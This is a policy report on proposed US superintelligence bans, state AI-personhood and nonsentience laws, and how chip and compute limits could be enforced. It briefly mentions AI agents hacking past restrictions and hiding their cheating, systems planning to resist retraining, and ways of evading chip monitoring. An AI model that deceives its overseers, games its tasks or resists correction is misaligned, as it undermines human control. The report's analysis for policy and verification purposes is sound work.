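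Three weeks later the sponsors had narrowed the wording. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their release of 23 September, in which a superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that only equals humans would therefore be legal, though the release still does not specify which humans. The release also mentions overthrowing the federal government but no longer mentions undermining it, a word that could have applied to a tool for mass-producing political lies. The threshold is still much lower than in the statement of October 2025, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as targeting AI "vastly more capable than humans".

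Much of this makes little practical difference, because the precursor clause could make a system illegal even if it were nowhere near superintelligent. The sponsors say in their release that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes from this that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop today.

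Reason is clearly right about hacking, given the summer's incidents. The evidence on deception is almost as strong, since the OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating. The evidence on research is less clear. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the use of AI in research. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI explains more than half of the difference, so the rate without AI would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster. A judge would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

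Reason argues that this does not matter, because no adverb qualifies the word "automate". But the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, and a court could take that to mean the whole process rather than the many parts that models already do. Courts also usually give little weight to sponsors' press releases. The narrower reading is plausible, though few companies would rely on it when an executive could face 20 years in prison.

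Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would not pause small models without any of the listed abilities. It would pause further development of the products that most people know, such as Claude and ChatGPT. The precursor clause might also require their makers to stop offering them until they had removed the forbidden abilities. Removing the ability to do AI research would mean removing much of the ability to program, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

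### Two narrower bills, and some others

Sanders had tried a different approach six months earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop the construction of new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. It would also bar exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards. The bill's findings, listed in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

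S. 4214 would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. The bill does not need to define superintelligence, because an inspector can see whether a data centre is being built. But the ban would be imprecise. A company could go on training larger models in its existing data centres, while a hospital group that wanted new computing capacity to run a harmless diagnostic model might have to wait. The country would also bear the economic cost of the halt. The moratorium would put pressure on Congress to pass the safety law, because the AI industry would push hard for the halt to end. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day and had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

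The mildest of the three bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI, defined as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by the AI, according to Congress Docket. The bill defines superintelligence, partly by long-term autonomous operation, but only as something for officials to watch for, so an imprecise definition would do less damage than in a criminal ban.

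Developers who broke the bill's rules would pay at least $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry is investing. A company months ahead of its rivals might simply pay the minimum, so the bill's power to deter would depend on how far above the minimum officials were willing to set the fines.

Testing by a federal office has more support in Congress than prohibition. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and a December 2025 summary from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department programme much like Hawley's. Rep. Obernolte's office has published a discussion draft that would formally establish an AI standards centre within the Commerce Department and define terms such as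 "frontier developer" and "independent verification organisation". So far the federal government relies on developers' consent. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The effect of Alex Sobel's bill in Britain would depend almost entirely on where Parliament drew the line between superintelligence and existing systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is already binding, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and puts extra duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models. It does not forbid anyone to build more capable models.

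### Ability, compute or purpose

Lawmakers can define a forbidden system by its abilities, the computation used to build it, or its intended purpose. Sanders and Casar rely mainly on ability, which is what people fear. But a law based on ability prohibits a result rather than specific actions by developers. A system's abilities also depend on its surroundings. For example, a thousand agents that share a message board can do things that one agent cannot. A user may also find an ability that the developer's tests missed, which could put the company in breach of the law.

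A ban based on what a system can do would also cover some research it isn't meant to stop. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a small model to be deceptive so they can study how models deceive people. Possessing such a model would break a ban on deceptive systems unless the law exempted these researchers.

A compute threshold is much easier to apply, because an engineer can calculate the total before the training run starts. But compute measures ability only roughly, and it becomes a worse measure every year. If algorithmic progress continues at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. By the end of 2028, developers could match today's largest systems while staying close to the Sanders-Casar threshold.

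If a developer spends 10^22 FLOP adding new skills to a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a compute threshold might apply to the new work only if the law adds the two figures together. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does so, which closes a loophole. A compute threshold would also cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather, although few people train such narrow models at that scale.

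Defining a banned system by its purpose works well for products with one use, which is why the European prohibitions do it, but general-purpose models have thousands of uses. A law against trying to build superintelligence would apply to several companies now, because they have announced that goal, but they could comply by announcing a different one and training the same models. It would also not cover the scenario that worries safety researchers most, in which a company that means no harm builds a more capable system than it intended. Purpose is most useful as a legal defense, protecting researchers who build a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception.

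The European AI Act combines two of these definitions. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer can present evidence that the model does not, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that do. This arrangement is sensible, and it works partly because a developer whom officials classify wrongly only has to do some unnecessary testing and reporting. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same mistake could lead to the company being dissolved. Heavier penalties require more precise definitions, but the bill attaches its heaviest penalties to its least precise phrases. A better draft would use the precursors to trigger inspection, and reserve prison for people who trained above a published limit or defied a direct order to stop.

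In September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The order would not change the meaning of a statute that defines its own terms, but it might lead voters to think that Congress was debating a ban on all AI.

### Would it survive in court?

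The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Defendants would argue that the precursor clause is too vague to do this, and their closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). That case concerned a federal law that imposed longer sentences on people previously convicted of burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or any other conduct with "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court struck down the catch-all because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or decide how much was enough. The precursor clause similarly combines specific examples with a general phrase, "could lead to", with no clear test for when it applies.

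The government could reasonably reply that a jury in an AI case would be assessing a real model, whereas the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine the typical version of a crime. The Court said there that it did not doubt laws that depend on the risk of what a defendant actually did. This argument would probably save the six listed traits, or at least the more concrete ones. It is weaker for "could lead to", because the jury would have to predict what a trait might produce in systems that do not exist yet. A court could strike out that phrase and leave the rest in force.

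Rules from the new department could make the ban more precise, for example by specifying a published test and the score that makes a model illegal. The Supreme Court has let officials fill in the details of a crime before. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it allowed the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of banned substances. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear. Congress would therefore have to give the department express power to define the traits. It would also have to delay the penalties until the definitions existed, or developers would not know at first what was a crime.

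The free-speech objection is that AI research consists largely of writing code and sharing ideas. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but they allow governments to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not its message. A ban on running a huge computation, or on offering the result to the public, would be even easier to defend. Publishing a paper about a better training method is much closer to ordinary speech. The Sanders-Casar bill covers development, possession, funding and deployment, so it would mostly not restrict papers. The research restrictions in the MIRI drafts would be much harder to defend in an American court. Putting them in a treaty would not help, because the Supreme Court's leading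 opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) holds that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

Supporters of a ban often cite nuclear law in reply, and it is a strong precedent for controlling conduct. Since 1954 a private company has needed federal permission to build a reactor and again to operate it, much like the two approvals in the Act, and no court has recognised a right to enrich uranium as a scientific experiment. Nuclear law is a weaker precedent for controlling ideas. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 a federal judge used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

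Nuclear law also has an advantage over AI law because it defines its most dangerous materials physically, as plutonium or as uranium enriched in particular isotopes, which a laboratory can measure. It defines an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, which is to be a weapon or to help develop one. Nobody has found a comparable physical measurement for intelligence. The closest is compute, which is a less reliable guide to a model's intelligence than an isotope ratio is to the danger of a uranium sample, and it becomes less reliable each year.

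## Do any laws restrict self-aware machines?

No American law forbids building a machine that has feelings or is aware of itself. Four states have passed laws that touch on the subject, but they only settle who counts as a legal person. The closest thing to a criminal ban was a 2026 Tennessee bill aimed at chatbots that behave as if they have feelings, whether or not they actually do.

### Feeling, self-knowledge and appearance

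People confuse several things when they talk about "self-aware AI". A *sentient* machine would have experiences that feel good or bad. A *self-modelling* machine represents itself and its situation, such as what it can do, who runs it and who can switch it off. A mouse almost certainly feels pain but has little understanding of what it is. A warehouse robot tracks its own position, battery and damage, but nobody supposes that the damage feels bad to it. A machine can also merely *seem* sentient, for example by saying that it is lonely.

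People want to forbid each of these for different reasons. A sentient machine could suffer, and software is easy to copy. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, imagines a programmer creating billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. A self-modelling machine might be hard to control, because a system that knows its operators can retrain it could plan to stop them. A machine that seems sentient can deceive people, who may give it their money or their secrets, or take its side against engineers who want to switch it off.

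Lawmakers have mostly not restricted machines that model themselves, and self-modelling would be a poor target for regulation. A ban would cover current chatbots, which can name their maker, describe some of their limits and sometimes recognise a test, as well as self-driving cars, which need data on their own width. It would also discourage developers from building systems that accurately report when a task is beyond them, which is a useful safety feature. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems that modify themselves, but a program can rewrite its own code without having a model of itself.

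### Who counts as a person

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, such as a company, a city or a ship. The ability to feel matters little to whether something is a legal person, since shell companies are legal persons and dogs are not.

Idaho acted first, in 2022. In two sentences, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and protects the status of companies and other bodies that the state already recognised. AI was a secondary concern. According to Liebman, Representative Tammy Nichols told senators that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared rights for animals. When a colleague asked whether anyone was seeking such rights in Idaho, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive". Her AI example was a planned robot brothel in Texas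 that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights. The first draft denied personhood to all "animals", a term that includes humans, and Nichols returned a week later with a replacement.

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361*, passed in 2023, is weaker. It excludes AI from the state's general definition of "person", which judges use to interpret other statutes. Legislators had dropped an earlier version that would have forbidden personhood outright for both AI and corporations.

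Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, as well as in weather, plants and astronomical objects. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, had environmentalists in mind, and campaigners who want legal rights for the Great Salt Lake testified against it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law in court, arguing in part that it violates the separation of powers.

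Tennessee joined them in April 2026. Its new law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

An Idaho laboratory that built a machine that suffers would break none of these laws. The machine could not sue the laboratory or own property, but Idaho could still punish cruelty to it without granting it personhood, as states do with dogs. Norm Thurston, who supported Utah's bill, said during the debate that the state had ways to ensure humane treatment of animals without giving them the rights of a person.

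### Bills that declare AI nonsentient

Two other states considered going further and denying that AI can feel. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" and rule that none may "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits". Cruelty laws assume that the victim can suffer, so the bill would make it hard for an Ohio judge to apply one to an AI system, however strong the evidence that it suffers. The bill explicitly covers superintelligence, so its declaration would also apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

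The Ohio bill would not stop anyone from building a sentient machine. Most of it would bar AI systems from owning anything, marrying or serving as company directors, and make the owner or user responsible for any harm. Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a clause-by-clause account for Ohio's legislators, that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed, but never uses the term. Feelings that arose by accident in a large model would be an obvious example of an emergent property.

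The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs that committee. In November 2026 he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December, so the bill is very unlikely to pass.

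Missouri's version, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", contains nearly the same provisions (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1746*). A House committee approved a revised text by 10 votes to 0. Mike Moon, who sponsored a similar bill in the state Senate, had tried an AI companion called Pi and complained that "it never told me that I was wrong". A lobbyist for the Missouri Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and drive away investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

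The Missouri House bill died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026. Ungovr, a website that tracks state law, attributes its failure to pressure from the Trump administration, which wants states to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband.

Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the state Senate. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* calls it a consciousness bill, while the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) describes a bill closer to Idaho's law that would deny personhood to AI and other inanimate objects. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of these ideas but can file only eight bills a year, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid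 Trump's order* (2026).

### A felony for seeming to feel

Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), proposed by two legislators in December 2025, would have made it a crime to knowingly train AI to "act as a sentient human", provide emotional support, act as a companion, or simulate a human being in appearance, voice or manner. The offence would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, compared with a maximum of 20 years for building a superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill. Injured users could also have sued for $150,000 without proving the size of their loss.

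Some of the bill's bans were easy to defend, such as the one on training AI to encourage suicide. But National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise core features of nearly every major chatbot. The bill excluded customer-service bots from its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot", but the crime was to train "artificial intelligence", which it defined much more broadly. Read literally, the exemption had no effect, and developers could have gone to prison for training an airline's booking line to sound human. The bill would still have allowed a machine that really suffered but sounded robotic.

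The legislators replaced the entire text with an order for a study. TACIR, the state commission that has to carry it out, schedules a final report for January 2027 in its *Research Plan* (2026). Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 405* (2026) would ban similar kinds of training and enforce the ban through lawsuits and court orders.

Several states have passed milder laws on how chatbots present themselves. From July 2027, Idaho will require the makers of conversational AI to disclose that it is AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, according to the law firm Orrick. Penalties are $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater. Minors get extra protection, including reminders at least every three hours in a long conversation. The disclosure tells people that they aren't talking to a human, but they could still believe that the program has feelings.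 A chatbot that told an adult "I am an AI, and I am frightened of being deleted" would meet the disclosure requirement.

### The case for not building one

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Building machines that can suffer would add suffering to the world, perhaps on an enormous scale, and nobody knows which designs would suffer. Not building them would also avoid a dilemma Liebman describes, in which denying rights to billions of suffering machines would be an atrocity, but granting them the vote, for example, could hand elections to whoever controlled the machines.

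Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself, so that its experiences seem to belong to someone. It must also have states that are bad for it, and be unable to recognise these states as products of its own processing, so that the badness seems real. On this view, a self-model is necessary for suffering but not sufficient. If Metzinger is right, engineers could prevent suffering by leaving out any one of the four.

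Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that today's kind of AI will become conscious. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, because brains evolved to regulate bodies that have to keep themselves going, and computers don't have to do this. He nevertheless argued in *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* (2023) that nobody should try to build a conscious machine, because the possible harm is so large. He also worries about machines that only seem conscious, since people find it hard not to respond to them as if they were, even when they know better.

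Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, suggests requiring a licence for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a "sentience candidate". *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) defines this as a system for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility. To get a licence, companies would have to follow a code of good practice and be open about their work. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge which precautions are proportionate. He also thinks the rules should cover more than current technology, because AI changes faster than law.

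### Nobody can test for it

Birch's approach has worked for animals. A review that Birch led in 2021 persuaded the British government to cover crabs, lobsters and octopuses in its animal sentience law. Researchers had looked at whether an animal guards a wound, for example, or tolerates an electric shock to keep a good shelter. This behaviour is useful evidence because a crab can't have learned it from human descriptions of pain.

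In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, had several language models play a game for points in which the highest-scoring choice came with a "pain" penalty described in words. Some models gave up points once the described pain became severe enough. Such a trade-off would count as evidence of feeling in a crab, but in a language model it may only reflect the many descriptions of pain in its training data. Birch calls this the gaming problem.

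Researchers can also look inside the model. In April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team reported structures in one of its models that resemble emotions and influence its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Researchers need a theory of consciousness to infer feelings from such structures, and the theories conflict. If engineers rebuilt a chatbot so that one central store of information fed all its parts at once, it would be a serious candidate for consciousness under global workspace theory, which equates consciousness with this kind of broadcasting. Under integrated information theory, which looks at the physical wiring and not the program, the same chatbot on ordinary chips would have almost no consciousness. Seth would point out that it is not alive. Supporters of all three views could agree on every fact about how the machine works and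 still disagree about whether it can suffer.

Disagreement about which systems could be conscious is a serious problem for Metzinger's moratorium, which covers research that "knowingly" risks consciousness. A company whose scientists agreed with Seth would see little risk and carry on, whereas a regulator who accepted global workspace theory might halt much of frontier AI. Inspecting data centres would not help much either, because suffering may not require a large computer. Some biologists suspect that honeybees, which have about a million neurons, can feel.

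A ban on deliberate attempts would be much easier to apply and would cost little, since few customers want software that can suffer. It would prevent some research on consciousness, and it would not cover feelings that arise by accident. Birch's licences, which are aimed at that case, would oblige companies to look for signs of sentience and report what they found, though they would not produce a test for it.

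*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost thinks these numbers do not make precautions necessary, but a one-in-four chance of a grave harm is usually a good reason to take them. However, inner experience need not include suffering, and the researchers were guessing without a test. Their estimate is a reasonable basis for licences and for a ban on deliberate attempts to build such AI, but a weak one for halting frontier AI.

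### Responsibility now, evidence later

Rost mainly objects that none of the state laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and that none distinguishes current AI from future AI. Rost overstates the problem in saying that such laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote. But until Utah's legislature does so, the state's judges and officials cannot recognise an AI system as a person, whatever scientists discover.

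Rost reports that when someone asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the belief that humans bear the image of God. No experiment could overturn that belief, so a legislator who holds it has little reason to include a review clause.

Supporters reply that legislators cannot wait for the science, because machines are already causing harm and someone has to be liable. Maynard wants to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, says that if a self-driving car were a legal person, a pedestrian it injured might have no claim against its maker.

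This is a good reason to make humans and companies liable, and perhaps to deny AI personhood, but neither requires deciding whether AI is sentient. A dog's owner is liable for its bites even though the dog can feel. The danger is also some way off, since according to Liebman no American court has recognised an AI system as a person. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, thinks it is more urgent to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules are very different. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* similarly criticises bills against personhood for ignoring this question.

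The Ohio bill partly addresses this by making developers liable for defects under product liability rules. But it also shields parent companies unless the injured person can prove something such as deliberate underfunding of a subsidiary or direct control over its AI decisions. Supporters promote the bill as a way to hold people accountable, but it could let the richest company avoid liability.

Rost suggests that the law expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a review be required if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Letting the whole law expire would be risky, because the liability rules would lapse along with the statement about sentience. Ohio's legislators could delete that statement without changing owners' liability.

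## Could a ban be enforced?

Computer chips are easy to count, and most plans for enforcing a ban on frontier AI depend on counting them. Critics make a serious case that chips are the wrong thing to monitor.

A trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can run, and even a very capable one fits on a portable hard drive. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would limit the computation used to train models, and they estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these for anyone to download, and inspectors cannot recall the copies.

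Improving on those models takes people and ideas more than machinery. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in two strong models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000, which a start-up or a university department can afford. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every such machine in the world.

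Algorithms are also improving threefold each year. If that continues, McGinnis's picture of AI research in a garage may eventually become accurate.

Advocates of a ban accept most of this, but they reply that an idea tested on eight chips produces a frontier model only when somebody runs it on thousands of chips for months, and that a copied file gives its new owner only a model that already exists. Governments could therefore control the chips instead.

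### The limits in the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and with training methods from an approved list. Because so many existing models already exceed the upper limit, further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

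Sixteen H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The owner of a legal, unregistered machine of this size could therefore cross the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in just over a week, but would have to run it without a break for about two years to reach the 10^24 operations covered by the main ban.

The limit on further training is weaker. The same machine would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so a small firm could download a published model and retrain it past the legal limit without giving inspectors a reason to visit. This gap matters because developers now get much of their models' improvement from this kind of training.

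The draft counts H100-equivalents, so as chips improve, fewer of them fit under the limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with its help. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip on average, so six such chips would nearly reach the limit.

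### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control, because so few companies can make them. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. Google is now a large rival, but its chips depend on the same manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins processors to their memory, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of that memory. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce all the main processors, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

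Under the draft, the monitoring body would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared data centre. Governments would halt AI chip production at any plant where the body could not do this. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and judged that tracking AI chips is feasible today. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because such plants are too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop chip production altogether, which would be drastic but simple because there are so few plants. The main complication is China's growing chip industry, since inspectors could monitor its plants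 only with China's consent.

### Finding the chips people already own

Chips that have already left the factory are a much bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. A determined government would do better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Still, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

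Governments could order owners to declare their chips and check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. They could also question the technicians who install cooling systems, offer to buy chips, and have police pose as black-market dealers. Each country would then give the monitoring body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters.

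| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Hard |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Very hard |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | No attempt |

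For clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips, each deadline falls just before the owner could finish a forbidden training run. The agreement's articles are stricter and less realistic because they give governments only 120 days to register everything.

Satellites can help find the largest sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and analysts can usually recognise it by its cooling equipment and power lines. Smaller sites start to look like any other building. Electricity use is also becoming a less reliable guide to computing power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s after three years. The world also had around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and somebody could hide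 AI chips inside an ordinary one. For these reasons, the same study recommends tracking chips from the factory through every resale rather than searching for buildings.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a monitored site would have to tell permitted use from forbidden training. Companies could still run existing models to answer customers' questions, which is called *inference*. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, while inference needs much less traffic between them. Inspectors could therefore cap the speed of the links between groups of chips, which would leave enough for inference but make a large training run too slow to be practical.

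Training is becoming harder to distinguish from inference. Developers now do a good deal of training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts looks much like inference.

Inspectors could also require operators to declare what their chips did, then repeat a sample of the jobs on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If an operator disguised forbidden training as ordinary work in one job out of ten, the chance that a random sample of 50 jobs would include none of the disguised ones would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Sampling cannot expose undeclared work, but cameras and power meters could.

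Chips that could report how they were being used would make enforcement cheaper and less intrusive. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because the government under inspection may own them and could tamper with them. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think the option of keeping chips off makes the problem solvable, since whoever controls a building can cut its power.

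The weak point is the treatment of secret facilities. Armies and intelligence agencies also have large data centres, and Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which would make those sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

### How fast the limits would weaken

The figures in the table hold only if training methods don't improve. If algorithmic progress kept cutting the compute needed to train a given model to a third each year, a model that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years. The 16-chip machine that once needed two years to train it would finish in 27 days. A little over four years after signing, training the same model would take less than 10^22 FLOP and would no longer require approval.

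By the same calculation, matching one of 2025's largest training runs (10^26 FLOP) within twelve months would take about 3,200 H100s with that year's methods. Two years of progress in methods would cut that to about 350, and four years to about 40. After five years it would take 13, few enough for anybody to own legally without registering them. Even the 3,200-chip cluster is too small for satellites to find reliably.

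Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They divide enforcement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Chip tracking would work in principle at any threshold, but smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Hidden chips would usually wear out within a few years, and their owners could not easily replace them. But over five years, algorithmic progress would make each surviving chip about 240 times as useful for reaching a given ability, which would far outweigh the loss of chips to wear.

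Threefold a year is a past average. One invention, the *transformer* design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of average progress at once. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such invention. But past progress came from a large, well-funded field that could test its ideas on enormous computers. Progress would be slower without the money and the computers, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

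### Restricting research

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work that makes cheating easier, such as methods for training a model across many scattered sites and the design of more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still build AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The monitoring body's staff would allow some restricted research under supervision.

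Scher said in the 2025 talk that the checks on research were a weak point of the plan. The 2026 paper on these checks lists 28 possible methods. The US and Chinese governments could interview people who used to work on frontier AI, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. They could also monitor where those people work, and the treaty proposed in If Anyone Builds It would extend this to their whereabouts. Auditors could work full-time inside the companies most likely to break the rules. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read everything and that nobody had fooled it.

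Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably catch the most secret projects. Governments already know how to run whistleblower schemes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Some violators would have to risk being caught. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, so a secret team with a new training method would want to test it on a big cluster. Governments would know about most big clusters, and inspectors there could check the code for unfamiliar methods before a run began. They could also test finished models, because if models trained with the same amount of computation kept getting better, somebody would be using better algorithms or data. Neither check works on a project that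 has its own hidden cluster.

The number of people to watch is manageable if only the leading companies matter. Interviewing all of their roughly 5,000 technical staff twice a year would take about 40 interviews each working day. Doing the same for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 560 a day. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with some basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, which is too many to interview.

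Still, a research ban that most people obeyed would keep the chip controls effective for years longer. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its present speed, methods would improve by about 12 per cent a year, and the hundredfold gain would take about 42 years instead of four. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because a few hundred people seem to do the most important work, and the most committed of them might carry on despite the ban.

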